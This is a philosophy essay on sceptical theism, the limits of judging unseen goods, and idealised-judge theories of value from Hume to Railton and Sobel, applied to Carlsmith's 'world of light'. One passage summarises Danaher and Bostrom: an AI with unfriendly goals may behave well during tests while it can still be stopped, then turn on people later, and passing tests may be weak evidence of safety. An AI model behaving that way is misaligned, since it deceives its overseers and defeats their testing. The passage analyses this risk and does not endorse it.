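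Michael Bergmann argued in 2001 that, like the gardener who has only grown habaneros, we have no good reason to think that the possible goods we know of are representative of the possible goods there are. He said the same about possible evils, and about the ways permitting an evil may be necessary for a good. Nobody picked the goods we know of at random or has a complete list to compare them with. Bergmann claims only that we can't tell whether our sample is representative. He thinks an atheist could equally well accept that our understanding of value "falls miserably short" of the truth.

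The part about connections concerns ignorance of means. God's aim might be something we already value, and the fawn's death might serve it in a way we can't trace, as with the grandmaster's sacrifice. The part about unknown goods concerns ignorance of ends. It is harder to assess because we discover an entirely new thing worth wanting much less often than we discover that something unpleasant led to something we wanted. People who came late to music or to parenthood do sometimes describe finding such a new good.

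If Bergmann is right, a judge may have trouble using the table. Jonback observes that Bergmann's claims suggest we cannot put any probability on our being able to see the goods that would justify suffering. The judge then doesn't know whether to read the top row or the bottom one. Starting from even odds, she could say only that the probability of a good reason is between 9% and just under 50%.

Bergmann seems to think that unexplained suffering is no evidence against God's existence. This is difficult to reconcile with Almeida and Oppy's proof, since every value in that range is still below 50%. He would have to say either that we are about as likely to imagine a reason as to detect one, or that we are too ignorant to use probabilities here. The second answer would also rule out the judge's initial 50%.

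She can avoid some of this difficulty by asking about particular kinds of reason. If the fire had cleared the ground for a rare orchid, a botanist could probably have found that out. If a careful search finds no such benefit, that is good evidence against reasons of that kind, but almost no evidence against reasons that no human could grasp. Similarly, Carlsmith can be fairly confident that the world of light contains no happy puppies, because he knows what they look like.

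### The child in the woods

The best-known objection to sceptical theism is that anyone who took it seriously would not know how to act. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) illustrates the objection with a walker in the woods who finds a small child tied to a tree, bleeding heavily and close to death. Most people would untie the child and call an ambulance. But a walker who thinks that suffering may be necessary for goods beyond her understanding seems to face a dilemma. If she helps, she may prevent some greater good, and if she walks on, she may permit something terrible.

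Almeida and Oppy argue that Bergmann's doubts about value can't stop Rowe's inference without also disrupting the moral reasoning that everyone relies on. When we decide to help the child, we look for a reason not to, find none, and conclude that there isn't one, which is the same step Rowe takes.

Some theists answer that God has told them to help. But then they need to know what God has commanded. Critics reply that people usually tell genuine commands from spurious ones by asking which God would have reason to give. For example, someone draws a noseeum inference if they conclude that God never made a rule against cooking a goat in its mother's milk because they see no reason for one.

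David Anderson's answer is more interesting, and uses a distinction that Wykstra drew in 1984. A good may require that someone permit an evil without requiring that the evil happen. For example, a mother could make her son do his homework, but she leaves it to him so that he can learn responsibility, even though he may get an embarrassing mark. Her plan doesn't require the bad mark, so he doesn't spoil it if he does the homework. Perhaps God leaves the child's rescue to passers-by in the same way, and the walker who calls an ambulance doesn't spoil God's plan. This answer handles the child's case fairly well, but it works less well for the fawn, because nobody is nearby who could learn responsibility by helping it.

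Another answer is that the goods and evils we know of might be a fair sample of those that bear on human duties, even if they aren't a fair sample of those that bear on God's. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this answer promising, but says that sceptical theists have not developed it at much length and that Sharon Street, among others, has argued against it.

Daniel Howard-Snyder says that the problem comes from moral theory, not from claims about God. On some moral theories, what we ought to do depends on all the effects of our actions, which nobody knows, so those theories already leave us in doubt about our duties. On others, it depends on facts that we can find out, so unknown goods make no difference to our duties. Nick Trakakis and Yujin Nagasawa argued in 2004 that there was no good reason to expect any objectionable moral scepticism. Almeida and Oppy answered in *Reply to Trakakis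 and Nagasawa* that this argument doesn't address the central point of their objection.

Anyone who is merely unsure about unseen goods also has a simpler answer. An unseen good might depend on leaving the child there, or just as easily on rescuing the child. Unless the walker has some reason to think that leaving the child is more likely to serve such a good, the two possibilities cancel out, and she should act on what she can see. A theist who believes that every evil that happens serves some good may find it harder to give this answer, though she presumably also believes that God would have good reason to permit a rescue.

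### Doubt about value in general

A related objection is that the same doubt applies to every judgement of overall value, because an event's overall value includes the value of all its consequences. If our failure to see what good the fawn's death did doesn't entitle us to infer that it was bad overall, we can't make the same inference about anything else. Bergmann largely concedes this. Sceptical theists can add that nobody knows all the consequences of anything, so we were never entitled to such judgements.

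A judge who concedes that there may be a good reason she cannot see can still say that the fawn's agony was bad in itself, and that there was some reason to prevent it. She can also assess a decision, such as the physician's in Baron and Hershey's bypass case, without knowing everything that followed from it.

But Carlsmith has to say whether one whole world is better than another, which he can't do if he gives up judging overall value. If he judges by expected value, as the physician did, he needs some probability that the machines of light are worth having, and his failure to see their value gives him very little basis for estimating it.

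### Could anyone use this defence?

CORNEA explains why people can say that God may have reasons they can't see without having to excuse a burglar in the same way. The burglar is human, and a good reason for taking someone's television would probably be one that other people could recognise. If he had such a reason, he would probably mention it in court. If he doesn't mention one, the judge is in roughly the situation described in the top row of the table.

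The excuse that an agent may have good reasons the judge cannot see becomes stronger the more the agent's understanding exceeds the judge's. This is a problem because a very intelligent agent could also be cruel or have worthless aims, and its victims would be just as unable to follow its plans. Someone could defend that agent with the same comparison to parents and infants.

This defence removes a piece of evidence against the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent has good reasons. Suppose a judge would almost never see a good reason even if there were one. If she starts out 50% confident that the agent has good reasons, she will still be almost 50% confident after seeing none, and if she starts at 5%, she will still be at almost 5%. To think well of the agent, she needs other evidence, such as a track record, though track records are limited evidence when the question is about ends.

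The same doubts can weaken those other grounds. A theist might say that God could have no good reason to deceive us into believing that the earth is very old, but a sceptical theist can't infer this from her failure to think of one. Bergmann and others reply that we can know how old the earth is without first proving that nobody is deceiving us. This seems fair for the age of the earth, since we can examine rocks, but it is less convincing for beliefs that rest entirely on God's word, such as the belief in an afterlife of eternal bliss.

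Carlsmith relies on the enlarged self's word in much the same way. If he can't understand its reasons for valuing the machines, it could also have reasons he can't understand for misleading him about them. He might think that a being that grew out of his own psychology would never lie to him, but then he is claiming to know what it would have reason to do, so he can't consistently call its reasons wholly mysterious.

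Danaher attributes a further problem to Rob Lovering. Every argument for God's existence seems to rely on some claim about what God would or wouldn't do. If we cannot say what a perfect being would do, a well-ordered universe is no more evidence for God than the fawn's death is evidence against him. Similarly, a judge who excuses an agent's apparent crimes because its purposes are unknowable should not treat its apparent kindnesses as evidence that it is good.

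Danaher finds something close to that second half in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Some critics had suggested keeping such a system in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in repeated tests. Bostrom answers that a system with unfriendly goals might behave well for as long as people could still stop it, then turn on them later. He refuses to infer that a system is benevolent because it appears to be, much as sceptical theists refuse to infer that something is really evil because it appears to be. Danaher says they both refuse because the agent can plan in ways the observer can't follow.

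Danaher thinks this may be absurd, because people would have to suspect every existing system of hiding its abilities, down to the self-driving cars of 2015. Or it may be correct, in which case people should be even more worried than Bostrom is, and should perhaps stop all work on artificial intelligence. Danaher doesn't choose between the two. The calculation with even odds suggests that the answer depends on the test. If a dangerous system would pass a test 99% of the time, passing it is hardly any evidence of safety, but a test that such a system would fail 90% of the time is worth running.

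## What standards of informed judgement have been proposed?

Carlsmith saw nothing good in the world of light, but this was very weak evidence about its value, because he would probably have seen nothing good in it whether or not it was good. He could ask instead what a better-placed judge would think of it. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have proposed standards of this kind for works of art, pleasures, actions and whole lives. They disagree about who the judge should be, how to improve her, and which of her responses counts. They also disagree about whether that response reveals the thing's value or creates it.

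A standard of informed judgement is attractive because ordinary preferences can be a poor guide to a person's well-being. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Ahmed, who wants to catch the 7pm train and wrongly believes that he has to leave home at 6. He therefore prefers leaving at 6 to leaving at 6.30, although he likes being at home and would catch the train either way. Some people's preferences also seem to be circular, as when someone prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. People also have preferences about strangers, such as those that lead them to give to charity, and satisfying these may do nothing for their own well-being. The usual response is to exclude preferences of this last kind and ask what the person would prefer if she were rational and knew the relevant facts.

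Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind theories like this. One is that a person's good must have some connection with what moves her, or could move her. The other is that the motivations we would have if we were fully informed are better than the ones we have now. Together they suggest a general schema:

X is good for A if and only if, and because, A after procedure P would hold attitude R towards X.

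In Ahmed's case, X is leaving at 6.30, P is telling him how long the journey takes, and R is preferring X to leaving earlier. As in Carlsmith's definition of idealising subjectivism, "because" means that the response makes X good. Sobel (2009) makes the same point in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, saying that the right sort of desire grounds the truth about what is good for someone and doesn't merely track it.

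Anyone who uses the schema has to choose P without presupposing the answer. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, calls an idealisation substantive if it requires the improved person to desire whatever is worthy of desire, regardless of her own motives. A procedural idealisation requires only such things as coherent preferences and accurate forecasts, so it doesn't directly rule out any particular object of desire. This neutrality isn't enough, because a rule that counted only the desires a person has on Tuesdays would also be neutral between objects but would have nothing to do with what she really cares about.

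### The key in the cask

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume thought that beauty is a matter of feeling and that a feeling can't be false, yet he thought it absurd to rank a minor poet as Milton's equal. His solution was to judge art by the joint verdict of "true judges", critics who have good sense, delicate taste and a lot of practice, have compared many works, and have freed themselves from prejudice.

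Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what he meant by delicacy. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen tasted wine from a cask that everyone expected to be excellent. Both said it was good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them until somebody emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key proves that both men had tasted something that was really in the wine and that the people who laughed at them had missed it, but not that leather and iron make wine worse. If a third kinsman had said that the hint of iron was the best thing about the wine, the key would have confirmed his perception just as well. So the story shows how to check a judge's perception, but to get from accurate perception to correct approval, Hume also had to assume that human beings are alike enough for certain qualities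 to please nearly all of them when nothing interferes.

He allowed some exceptions. A man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no fault in any of these preferences. The two critics who disagreed about the concertgoer's new piece could therefore both be true judges, if they disagreed because of differences in age or temperament. In that case, she could not use Hume's standard to decide which of them to believe.

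Hume's readers disagree about whether his judges detect beauty or make things beautiful by their verdict. His story of the key found in a wine cask suggests that they detect it, since the key was there before anyone tasted the wine. But Hume also says the judges' joint verdict is the true standard of taste, and he denies that beauty is a quality in things themselves.

### People who have tried both

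John Stuart Mill proposed a standard in *Utilitarianism* (1861) for judging which of two pleasures is better. His competent judges are people who have experienced both. For Mill, if all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they morally ought to, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides.

Mill requires only that judges have experienced what they are judging. Sobel gives an example of why experience might matter. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet love it as soon as she tries it. A chemist could tell her everything about its sugars and acids without giving her much idea of whether she would like it.

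Mill's test has trouble with people who have tried both pleasures and chosen the one he thought worse. He knew that many people who love poetry when young later settle into idleness. He replied that the capacity for nobler feelings is fragile, and that these people had lost it before they chose, so they were no longer competent to judge. He may have been right about many of them, but an idler could equally say that people who prefer poetry have lost their capacity to enjoy doing nothing. A fair test would need some sign of lost capacity other than a preference for the supposedly lower pleasure.

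It is also unclear whether the judges' preference makes a pleasure better. Jeremy Bentham had identified a person's good with the sensation of pleasure. Sobel reads Mill as replacing Bentham's view with the competent judges test, and so helping to inspire the later view that informed preferences determine what is good for someone. Others read Mill as still a hedonist who treats the judges' preference as evidence of a quality the pleasure already has, which would mean that even unanimous judges could in principle be wrong.

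### Foreseeing one's own life

Mill's judges may be very unlike the person who wants their advice. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered a standard that makes each person her own judge. By this standard, her good on the whole is what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to her and adequately imagined what they would be like.

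Foresight and imagination have different roles. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. With foresight, she would know that she will be unhappy, but she might treat this as a dry statistic about some future person. Imagination is supposed to make her present desires respond to the unhappiness roughly as they would if she were already living through it.

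Modern writers often credit Sidgwick with the informed-desire account, but he had reservations about it. He observed that it defines a person's good entirely by facts about what she would desire, without saying that she ought to desire it. He thought it closer to common sense to say that our good on the whole carries a dictate of reason to pursue it. Many later philosophers adopted the account because it leaves out that dictate.

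### An observer with no stake

Roderick Firth (1952) explained what moral statements mean by appealing to an ideal observer, who is no particular person. Campbell (2018) reports in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* that this observer is omniscient, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human. "Omnipercipient" means that he can vividly imagine everything he knows, so he pictures the victims of a famine as well as knowing how many there are. Because he is disinterested and dispassionate, he doesn't favour his own child or hold a grudge. On Firth's theory, calling an act right means roughly that any such observer would morally approve of it.

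Firth wanted moral statements to be absolute, meaning that their truth doesn't vary with the speaker. "I approve of this" can be true when one person says it and false when another does, whereas the truth of "Any ideal observer would approve of this" is the same whoever says it. He achieves this by removing the particular person A from the schema, so his standard doesn't directly answer the question of what is good for A.

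Firth's list of the observer's traits leaves out kindness. He thought that love and compassion help a judge only because they tend to come with knowledge and disinterestedness, which were already on the list. Campbell disagrees and requires the observer to be benevolent, which he defines as caring impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. He also removes every psychological trait that the observer doesn't need in order to be informed, rational and benevolent.

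In the case of a burning fawn, Firth has to assume that a normal human being who vividly imagined its pain would want the pain to stop. That seems a safe assumption, although it depends heavily on the words "otherwise human". Campbell's observer would want the pain to stop because Campbell made him benevolent. Critics have called versions of the theory that include such virtues circular, since they seem to use a moral idea to explain morality. Firth himself saw no logical mistake in adding compassion but thought it unnecessary.

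### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tried to describe how a person's desires could be improved, in terms a psychologist could recognise. He called the process "cognitive psychotherapy". The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, and nobody uses praise, blame or rewards to influence her. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it.

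For example, a rich man who grew up hungry fills his house with tinned food. Each time he reaches for another tin, he reminds himself that he has enough for ten years and that the shop is across the road. His urge is irrational in Brandt's sense if these reminders would eventually make it fade, and rational if it would never fade, because facts and logic would then have influenced it as much as they can. Brandt accepted that even desires made permanent by early conditioning count as rational for this reason.

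Durability isn't obviously the same as merit. The man's hoarding might survive because it is deeply ingrained. Someone who keeps vividly imagining how comedians construct their jokes might stop enjoying comedy, but this would hardly show that comedy had been no good for her.

Brandt proposed that instead of asking what is good, people should ask what they would rationally desire, meaning what they would want after "cognitive psychotherapy", because that question is clearer and has a factual answer. He didn't claim that this is what people already mean by "good", so it would be odd to object that he misreported ordinary usage. It is still open to question whether the new question is a good replacement for the old one.

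### Lonnie's glass of milk

*Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) gives the most careful account of how an informed self bears on an uninformed one. Railton begins with what a person actually wants, and compares wanting something to finding sugar sweet. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, her tongue and the circumstances. Similarly, she wants a thing because of facts about the thing, her constitution and her situation. Railton calls these facts the "reduction basis" of the want.

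Actual wants are a poor guide to what is good for someone, since they often reflect ignorance or confusion. So Railton imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete information about his own body, mind, history and circumstances and the laws that govern them. This idealised person, A+, never chooses ineffective means to his ends. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

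Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows that clear fluids would soon help, how unpleasant Lonnie would find them, and what will happen if Lonnie drinks nothing. He would therefore want to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, or at least to act in a way that led to his drinking them.

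Railton says that Lonnie has an objective interest in clear fluids, and that something is non-morally good for a person if and only if it would satisfy one of that person's objective interests. "Non-morally" means that the question is what would benefit Lonnie, not what he morally ought to do. Railton sums up a person's good as, roughly, "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

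This looks like the general schema, but Railton denies that something is good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus would want it for him. The facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances give him an interest in clear fluids, and they also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A physicist who knew all the relevant facts might give a certain event a probability of one fifth, but her opinion would not make the probability one fifth. Lonnie's good still depends on what he is like, since the underlying facts include his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, including that of Lonnie-Plus.

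Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is also dehydrated but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad feels better and Lonnie doesn't, because Tad's wants matched his interests better. Tad's belief that they matched would not be enough to explain the difference, since Lonnie could be convinced that milk was good for him and still feel ill. People can also learn from such results. If Lonnie happens to drink water one day and feels better, he may start to want water whenever he feels ill in that way, even if he never hears the word "dehydration".

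Railton's account has some uncomfortable consequences. He concedes that some people might, by nature, need unappealing things to flourish. If these things are morally or aesthetically bad, he would say so, but he would not insist that they could never be good for anyone.

Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because they would restore his health, so his mistake in craving milk is about means. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks about things that are good for their own sake. In Zhuang's example, David, like Lonnie, is miserable abroad. He is about to listen to boring news on the radio because he doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang supposes that listening to music is good for David for its own sake, and asks how anyone could tell that David's ideal self would want him to go to the festival.

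Zhuang thinks the account is circular if we can tell only by already knowing that music is good for David. If we can tell because David already loves music, his good seems to depend on his present state of mind, and the account leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it. If we can tell because a fully informed David would love music, it isn't clear why this should matter to the actual David, who may feel nothing when he hears it.

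The first objection seems weaker than the others because it concerns how we find out what is good for David. There could be facts about his ears and temperament that make music good for him even if nobody can discover them. The last objection is harder to answer, but Railton's wording helps. David's ideal self has to imagine being back in David's condition, with David's tastes and capacity to acquire new ones. If David would be bored at the festival and would never come to like music, his ideal self has little reason to send him there.

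### Advice instead of example

Railton explains in a footnote why a simpler rule, that Lonnie should want whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, would not work. Lonnie-Plus presumably doesn't want any more information, because he knows that he has it all. If Lonnie copied him, Lonnie would have no interest in learning anything. But Lonnie-Plus could easily want Lonnie to learn more, since he can see how much harm Lonnie's ignorance does him.

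The advice model holds that what counts is what the idealised self would want the actual self to want or do. Michael Smith contrasted it with the "example model", on which the actual self should do what the idealised self would do. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's 1995 article *Internal Reasons*, describes the two models as different views of what one is trying to learn from one's fully rational self.

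Smith's own example was a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player is so angry that if he went over, he would probably hit his opponent in the face with his racket. He should therefore leave the court, and his rational self would want him to, even though that self would have no need to leave.

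Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the example model can accommodate such criticisms quite easily. He also thinks the advice model gives up an important idea that these theories were supposed to respect, that a person's reasons must be able to motivate her, at least when she is rational. The squash player's reason to leave could never motivate him if he were fully rational, because he would no longer be angry. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the adviser's advice depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology that it can't supply reasons of any other kind.

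That dispute is partly about what to call a reason. Advice is clearly more useful than example to someone like Lonnie, who has to choose a drink while he is still ignorant and unwell. But the advice is only as good as the adviser's ability to put himself in Lonnie's place. Railton warns that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own present desires when he imagines being A again. Giving someone enough information to find out his interests may also change him so much that his answers reflect the change. Railton compares this to how merely asking people about their preferences can alter what they say, and he recommends caution about such effects rather than general scepticism.

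### What we would be disposed to value

Railton and Brandt asked about one person's good or desires. *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), widened the question to what is valuable or right in general. Smith starts from a puzzle. Someone who judges that an act is right seems to be expressing a belief, but she also seems to have some motive to do it, and having a motive involves having a desire. Beliefs about the world are different from desires, so it is hard to see why the two should go together.

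A dispositional theory is meant to remove the puzzle by analysing value as what people would favour under suitable conditions. Suppose a woman believes that she would want to visit her sick aunt if she were thinking clearly, but she has no wish to go. Her belief is about what she would desire under better conditions, so her present indifference conflicts with her own standards. That would explain why such beliefs normally motivate people to some degree, and why they sometimes fail to when a person is exhausted or in despair.

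In *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted 1999), David Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't may not value smoking. The ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining the thing as completely and vividly as possible. "We" are the speaker and others with similar dispositions.

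Lewis accepts that his theory is subjective, since it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true. People can easily be wrong about what they would want to want if they imagined it properly. He admits that the theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that other things would have been valuable if we had had different dispositions.

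In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith defined right action by what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, according to Copp's summary in *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997). The survey article *Reasons for Action* reports that Smith's main condition for full rationality is full information, or at least the absence of relevant false beliefs. He also required correct deliberation, which includes making one's desires more coherent. He held that moral reasons exist only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances.

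Smith's theory starts from the claim that a person's reasons for action depend on what she would want if she were fully rational. Copp denies this claim. Sobel thinks it unlikely that fully rational people's desires would converge. He sees no more reason to expect an inconsistency behind every immoral act than behind every ugly painting, since immorality seems mean and selfish rather than self-contradictory. If he is right, Smith's standard would leave people with fewer moral reasons than they think they have, and possibly none.

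### How the theories compare

The table sets the theories against the schema. Its last column shows whether the response makes the thing valuable, as the word "because" requires.

| Theory | Who judges | Improvement (P) | Response (R) | Does R make the value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Good critics, jointly | Delicacy, practice, comparison, good sense, no prejudice | Approving of a work | Disputed |
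| Mill | People who know both pleasures | Experience of both | Preferring one, morality aside | Disputed |
| Sidgwick | A | Foreseeing and imagining all consequences | Desiring on the whole | Yes on the formula, but Sidgwick preferred to add a dictate of reason |
| Firth | Any ideal observer | Full knowledge and imagination, no partiality or passion, consistency | Moral approval | Yes, by the meaning of moral words |
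| Brandt | A | Repeated, vivid exposure to facts and logic | A desire that lasts | He replaces "good" with "rationally desired" |
| Railton | A+ | Full information, imagination and instrumental rationality | Wanting A to want it, if in A's place | No, facts about A do |
| Lewis | "We" | Full imaginative acquaintance | Wanting to want it | Yes |
| Smith | All fully rational agents | True beliefs and coherent desires | Wanting one's actual self to do it | Yes, if they converge |

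Sidgwick's formula fits the schema best, although he didn't fully accept it. Hume, Mill and Firth consult people other than A, who could approve of something that would do A no good. For example, a tone-deaf person may get nothing from an excellent symphony. Railton's standard avoids this problem, but it is narrower because it covers only what benefits A, and an act can be right or a painting beautiful without benefiting the person judging it.

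### Applying the standards to the world of light

Suppose Carlsmith first applies Mill's standard. The enlarged self is the obvious competent judge, since it understands the machines and presumably remembers what he felt about puppies. But Mill's test compares pleasures, and the enlarged self has said that what the machines compute is probably not conscious. If so, the machines feel no pleasure, and the only pleasure to be had from them is in contemplating them.

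Carlsmith could extend Mill's test to preferences between whole worlds, but he would then need to know whether the enlarged self can still enjoy a puppy. If it can't, it may be like the people who lost their taste for poetry, and Mill would have disqualified it as a judge. If it can, Carlsmith has found one apparently competent judge who prefers the machines. That is some evidence in their favour, but Mill required agreement among all or almost all of the people who knew both pleasures, so Carlsmith would need to consult more judges.

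The enlarged self may not meet Firth's standard. Its brain is the size of a galaxy, so it is hardly "otherwise human", and it may not be disinterested, since it is recommending its own favourite world. Carlsmith can treat it as a very well-informed party to the dispute. But he can't work out how an impartial observer would react, because the observer would have to imagine vividly something that Carlsmith has no concept of. He can therefore reject the enlarged self's claim to have settled the matter without being able to settle it himself.

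Campbell's benevolent observer, who cares only about the welfare of conscious creatures, would make the choice much easier. If the machines aren't conscious and do nothing for anyone who is, he would choose the puppies. Carlsmith could reach this verdict without understanding what the machines compute. But he would have to be confident that nothing except welfare has final value, which the enlarged self would presumably dispute.

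Under Railton's standard, Carlsmith should ignore what the enlarged self wants for itself and ask what it would want him to choose if it were back in his position. It might admit that it loves the machines and still recommend the puppies, just as a wine expert might advise a friend who hates wine to order beer. But it calls choosing the puppies a serious mistake, so it apparently wouldn't recommend them. Carlsmith should then ask whether it has put itself in his place or is still speaking from its own, the danger Railton pointed out.

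If it has, and it still recommends the machines, there must be facts about the present Carlsmith that make them good for him, as Lonnie's dehydration made water good for Lonnie. Carlsmith can ask what those facts are, and he might understand them even if he never understands the machines. The machines could be worth creating even if they do him no good, but Railton's account of a person's good wouldn't show that. Carlsmith also can't expect the sort of confirmation that Lonnie gets from feeling better a few hours after drinking the water. If he creates the machines, he will look at the light and the mirrors and feel much as he did before.

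## Can one judge know enough to compare very different lives?

The enlarged self prefers the machines of light to the puppies, but Carlsmith has more reason to listen to it if it can still appreciate both. Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton all rely on a judge who can understand every course open to a person and rank them from one point of view. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from the common thought that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once. She calls the imagined person with this information an "Ideal Advisor".

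Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already argued that this approach is "unworkable". Suppose that Agnes is 22 and could enter a convent, where she would spend her life in prayer, silence and manual work. She could also go into politics and spend it on speeches, bargains and elections. On the accounts Sobel attacks, the better life for Agnes is the one she would want for herself if she were fully informed. In outline, he argues as follows:

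1. To form that preference, a fully informed Agnes must appreciate what each life would be like for her.
2. She can appreciate some lives only by living them.
3. Living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias.
4. So there may be no single point of view from which she can compare them all.

Agnes might learn about the lives from reports, by living them one after another, or by living each with no memory of the others. Sobel finds a problem with each method.

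### Learning from reports

Suppose Agnes stays in her room and reads nuns' diaries, politicians' memoirs and a complete account of her own psychology. She remains more or less the same person, so nobody can object that living a very different life has warped her judgement. But reading about prayer may give her little idea of what it is like to pray every day for forty years, believing that someone is listening.

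How the reports present the facts may also matter. David Velleman made this objection to Brandt's theory in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). Brandt wanted people to bring the relevant facts vividly to mind, but there are many vivid ways to represent the same fact, and they may affect a person's desires differently. One diary might describe an hour in the chapel as perfect quiet, and another as sitting on cold stone while nothing happens. Both descriptions are vivid and true, so Brandt would need a further reason to prefer one.

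A defender of reports could answer that Agnes only needs to know whether she would be glad of a life, and that she can learn this without knowing what the life is like. This seems right for small choices, such as ordering pineapple when she has good evidence that she would love it. But suppose she learns from the reports that as a nun she would be glad she had entered the convent and would think politics shallow, while as a politician she would be glad she had stayed out and would think the convent a waste. She then has two accurate predictions about herself, but she can't tell from them which future self to agree with.

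### Living every life in turn

Agnes could get first-hand knowledge by living the lives one after another and remembering each as she begins the next. Stephen Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, calls this the "serial" version of the idea and illustrates what is wrong with it. Suppose a person's possible lives all include the year 1963. The news of Kennedy's assassination can shock her only in the first life she tries, because in every later one she already knows it is coming.

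If Agnes tries politics first, she will enter the convent after thirty years of late votes and hostile interviews, and may find the silence a wonderful rest. A nun who entered at 22 wouldn't experience the silence that way, so Agnes won't have learned what the convent would have been like for her at that age. If she tries the convent first, the ordinary compromises of politics may disgust her more than they would have disgusted a woman who grew up with them. Some lives can't be tried this way at all. Much of a politician's life consists of not knowing whether she will win, and Agnes can't experience that uncertainty again if she remembers the result.

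She can't fix this by trying every order. Ten lives can come in 3,628,800 orders, and each life comes first in only a tenth of them. Even if she ran through them all, she would still have to compare her first impression of the convent with her first impression of politics, which come from different runs. If she remembers the earlier run, her impression in the later one is no longer a first impression, and if she forgets it, she is no longer using the serial version.

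### Forgetting and remembering

In the "amnesia" version, Agnes lives each life with no memory of the others, and all her memories return at the end. Campbell compares this to a series of dreams. The dreamer takes each dream for reality while it lasts, but on waking she vividly remembers it and the earlier dreams, and knows that they were dreams.

Forgetting her other lives keeps them from affecting the one Agnes is living, but she has to remember them all to compare them. According to a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, Sobel thinks this is a problem because the returning memories give her a new outlook formed by all of the lives together, and suddenly recalling a life from that outlook may be very unlike living it. For example, she might remember being certain in the convent that God heard her, and being equally certain in parliament that nobody did. She can't believe both now,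 and whatever she does believe will affect how both memories seem to her.

The post sets out three further objections from Sobel. One is that there are "too many voices", because the fully informed Agnes will go on changing. On the day her memories return she might prefer the convent, and a year later, when she has got used to them, she might prefer politics. It seems arbitrary to pick one date as the right one. We can't assume that her preferences from different dates will agree, so combining them would require some way of trading them off. Rosati cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who defends an old view that comparing one person's satisfactions raises the same problem as comparing different people's.

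Sobel also suggests that the process might drive Agnes mad. We could require that the fully informed Agnes be sane, but perhaps anyone who stayed sane would be too different from Agnes to set the standard for her. Finally, he worries that after such rich experiences she might pity her original self so much that she thought that self would be better off dead, as people might think they would be after a severe brain injury. Her verdict might then reflect the contrast between the two conditions rather than how good the original Agnes's life is.

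These last two objections are guesses about the psychology of a hypothetical person, and they would not apply if the ideal judge turned out to be cheerful and kind. The problem about recall is harder to avoid. The purpose of the process is to give Agnes lives with conflicting outlooks, but at the end she has to assess them all from a single outlook.

### Scoring the lives

Campbell thinks an idealised comparison can still work if the judge considers only which life felt more satisfying from the inside, rather than which one she would want. The answers can differ, since a serial killer's life might conceivably be the most satisfying one open to someone whose informed self would be horrified by it.

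Campbell's judge remembers accurately how each moment felt at the time, whatever she came to think of it later. She compares the lives two at a time and can revisit them as often as she likes. A life scores two points for each comparison it wins, one if she can't tell which is better, and none if it loses. Suppose she can't choose between X and Y or between Y and Z, but is sure that X was more satisfying than Z. X then scores three points, Y two and Z one, so she can rank all three lives even though she was sure of only one comparison.

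This relies on Campbell's assumption that all experiences fall on a single scale of satisfaction. If someone can't say whether an hour of catch with his son was better than a good Thai meal, Campbell takes this to mean only that the two were close. He suggests making the meal gradually worse, with a hair in the food and then a huffy waiter, until the game of catch is clearly better.

That is persuasive about an evening out, but lives as different as Agnes's might be hard to compare even if they aren't close in value. Suppose her judge can't rank the convent against any political life, but can easily rank political lives, including a quiet career on the back benches, against one another. If the list includes ten worse political careers, the back benches score 21 points and the convent scores 11. If it includes ten better careers instead, the back benches score 1 and the convent still scores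 11. The convent has moved from below the back benches to above them, although neither life has changed. If the judge ties lives because they are close, this shift could be a response to useful evidence. If she ties them because she has no idea how to compare a convent with a political career, the shift only reflects which careers happened to be on the list.

Agnes may also object that she didn't ask which life would feel most satisfying. Many nuns would say that satisfaction isn't the point of being a nun.

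### The kind of person who can appreciate a life

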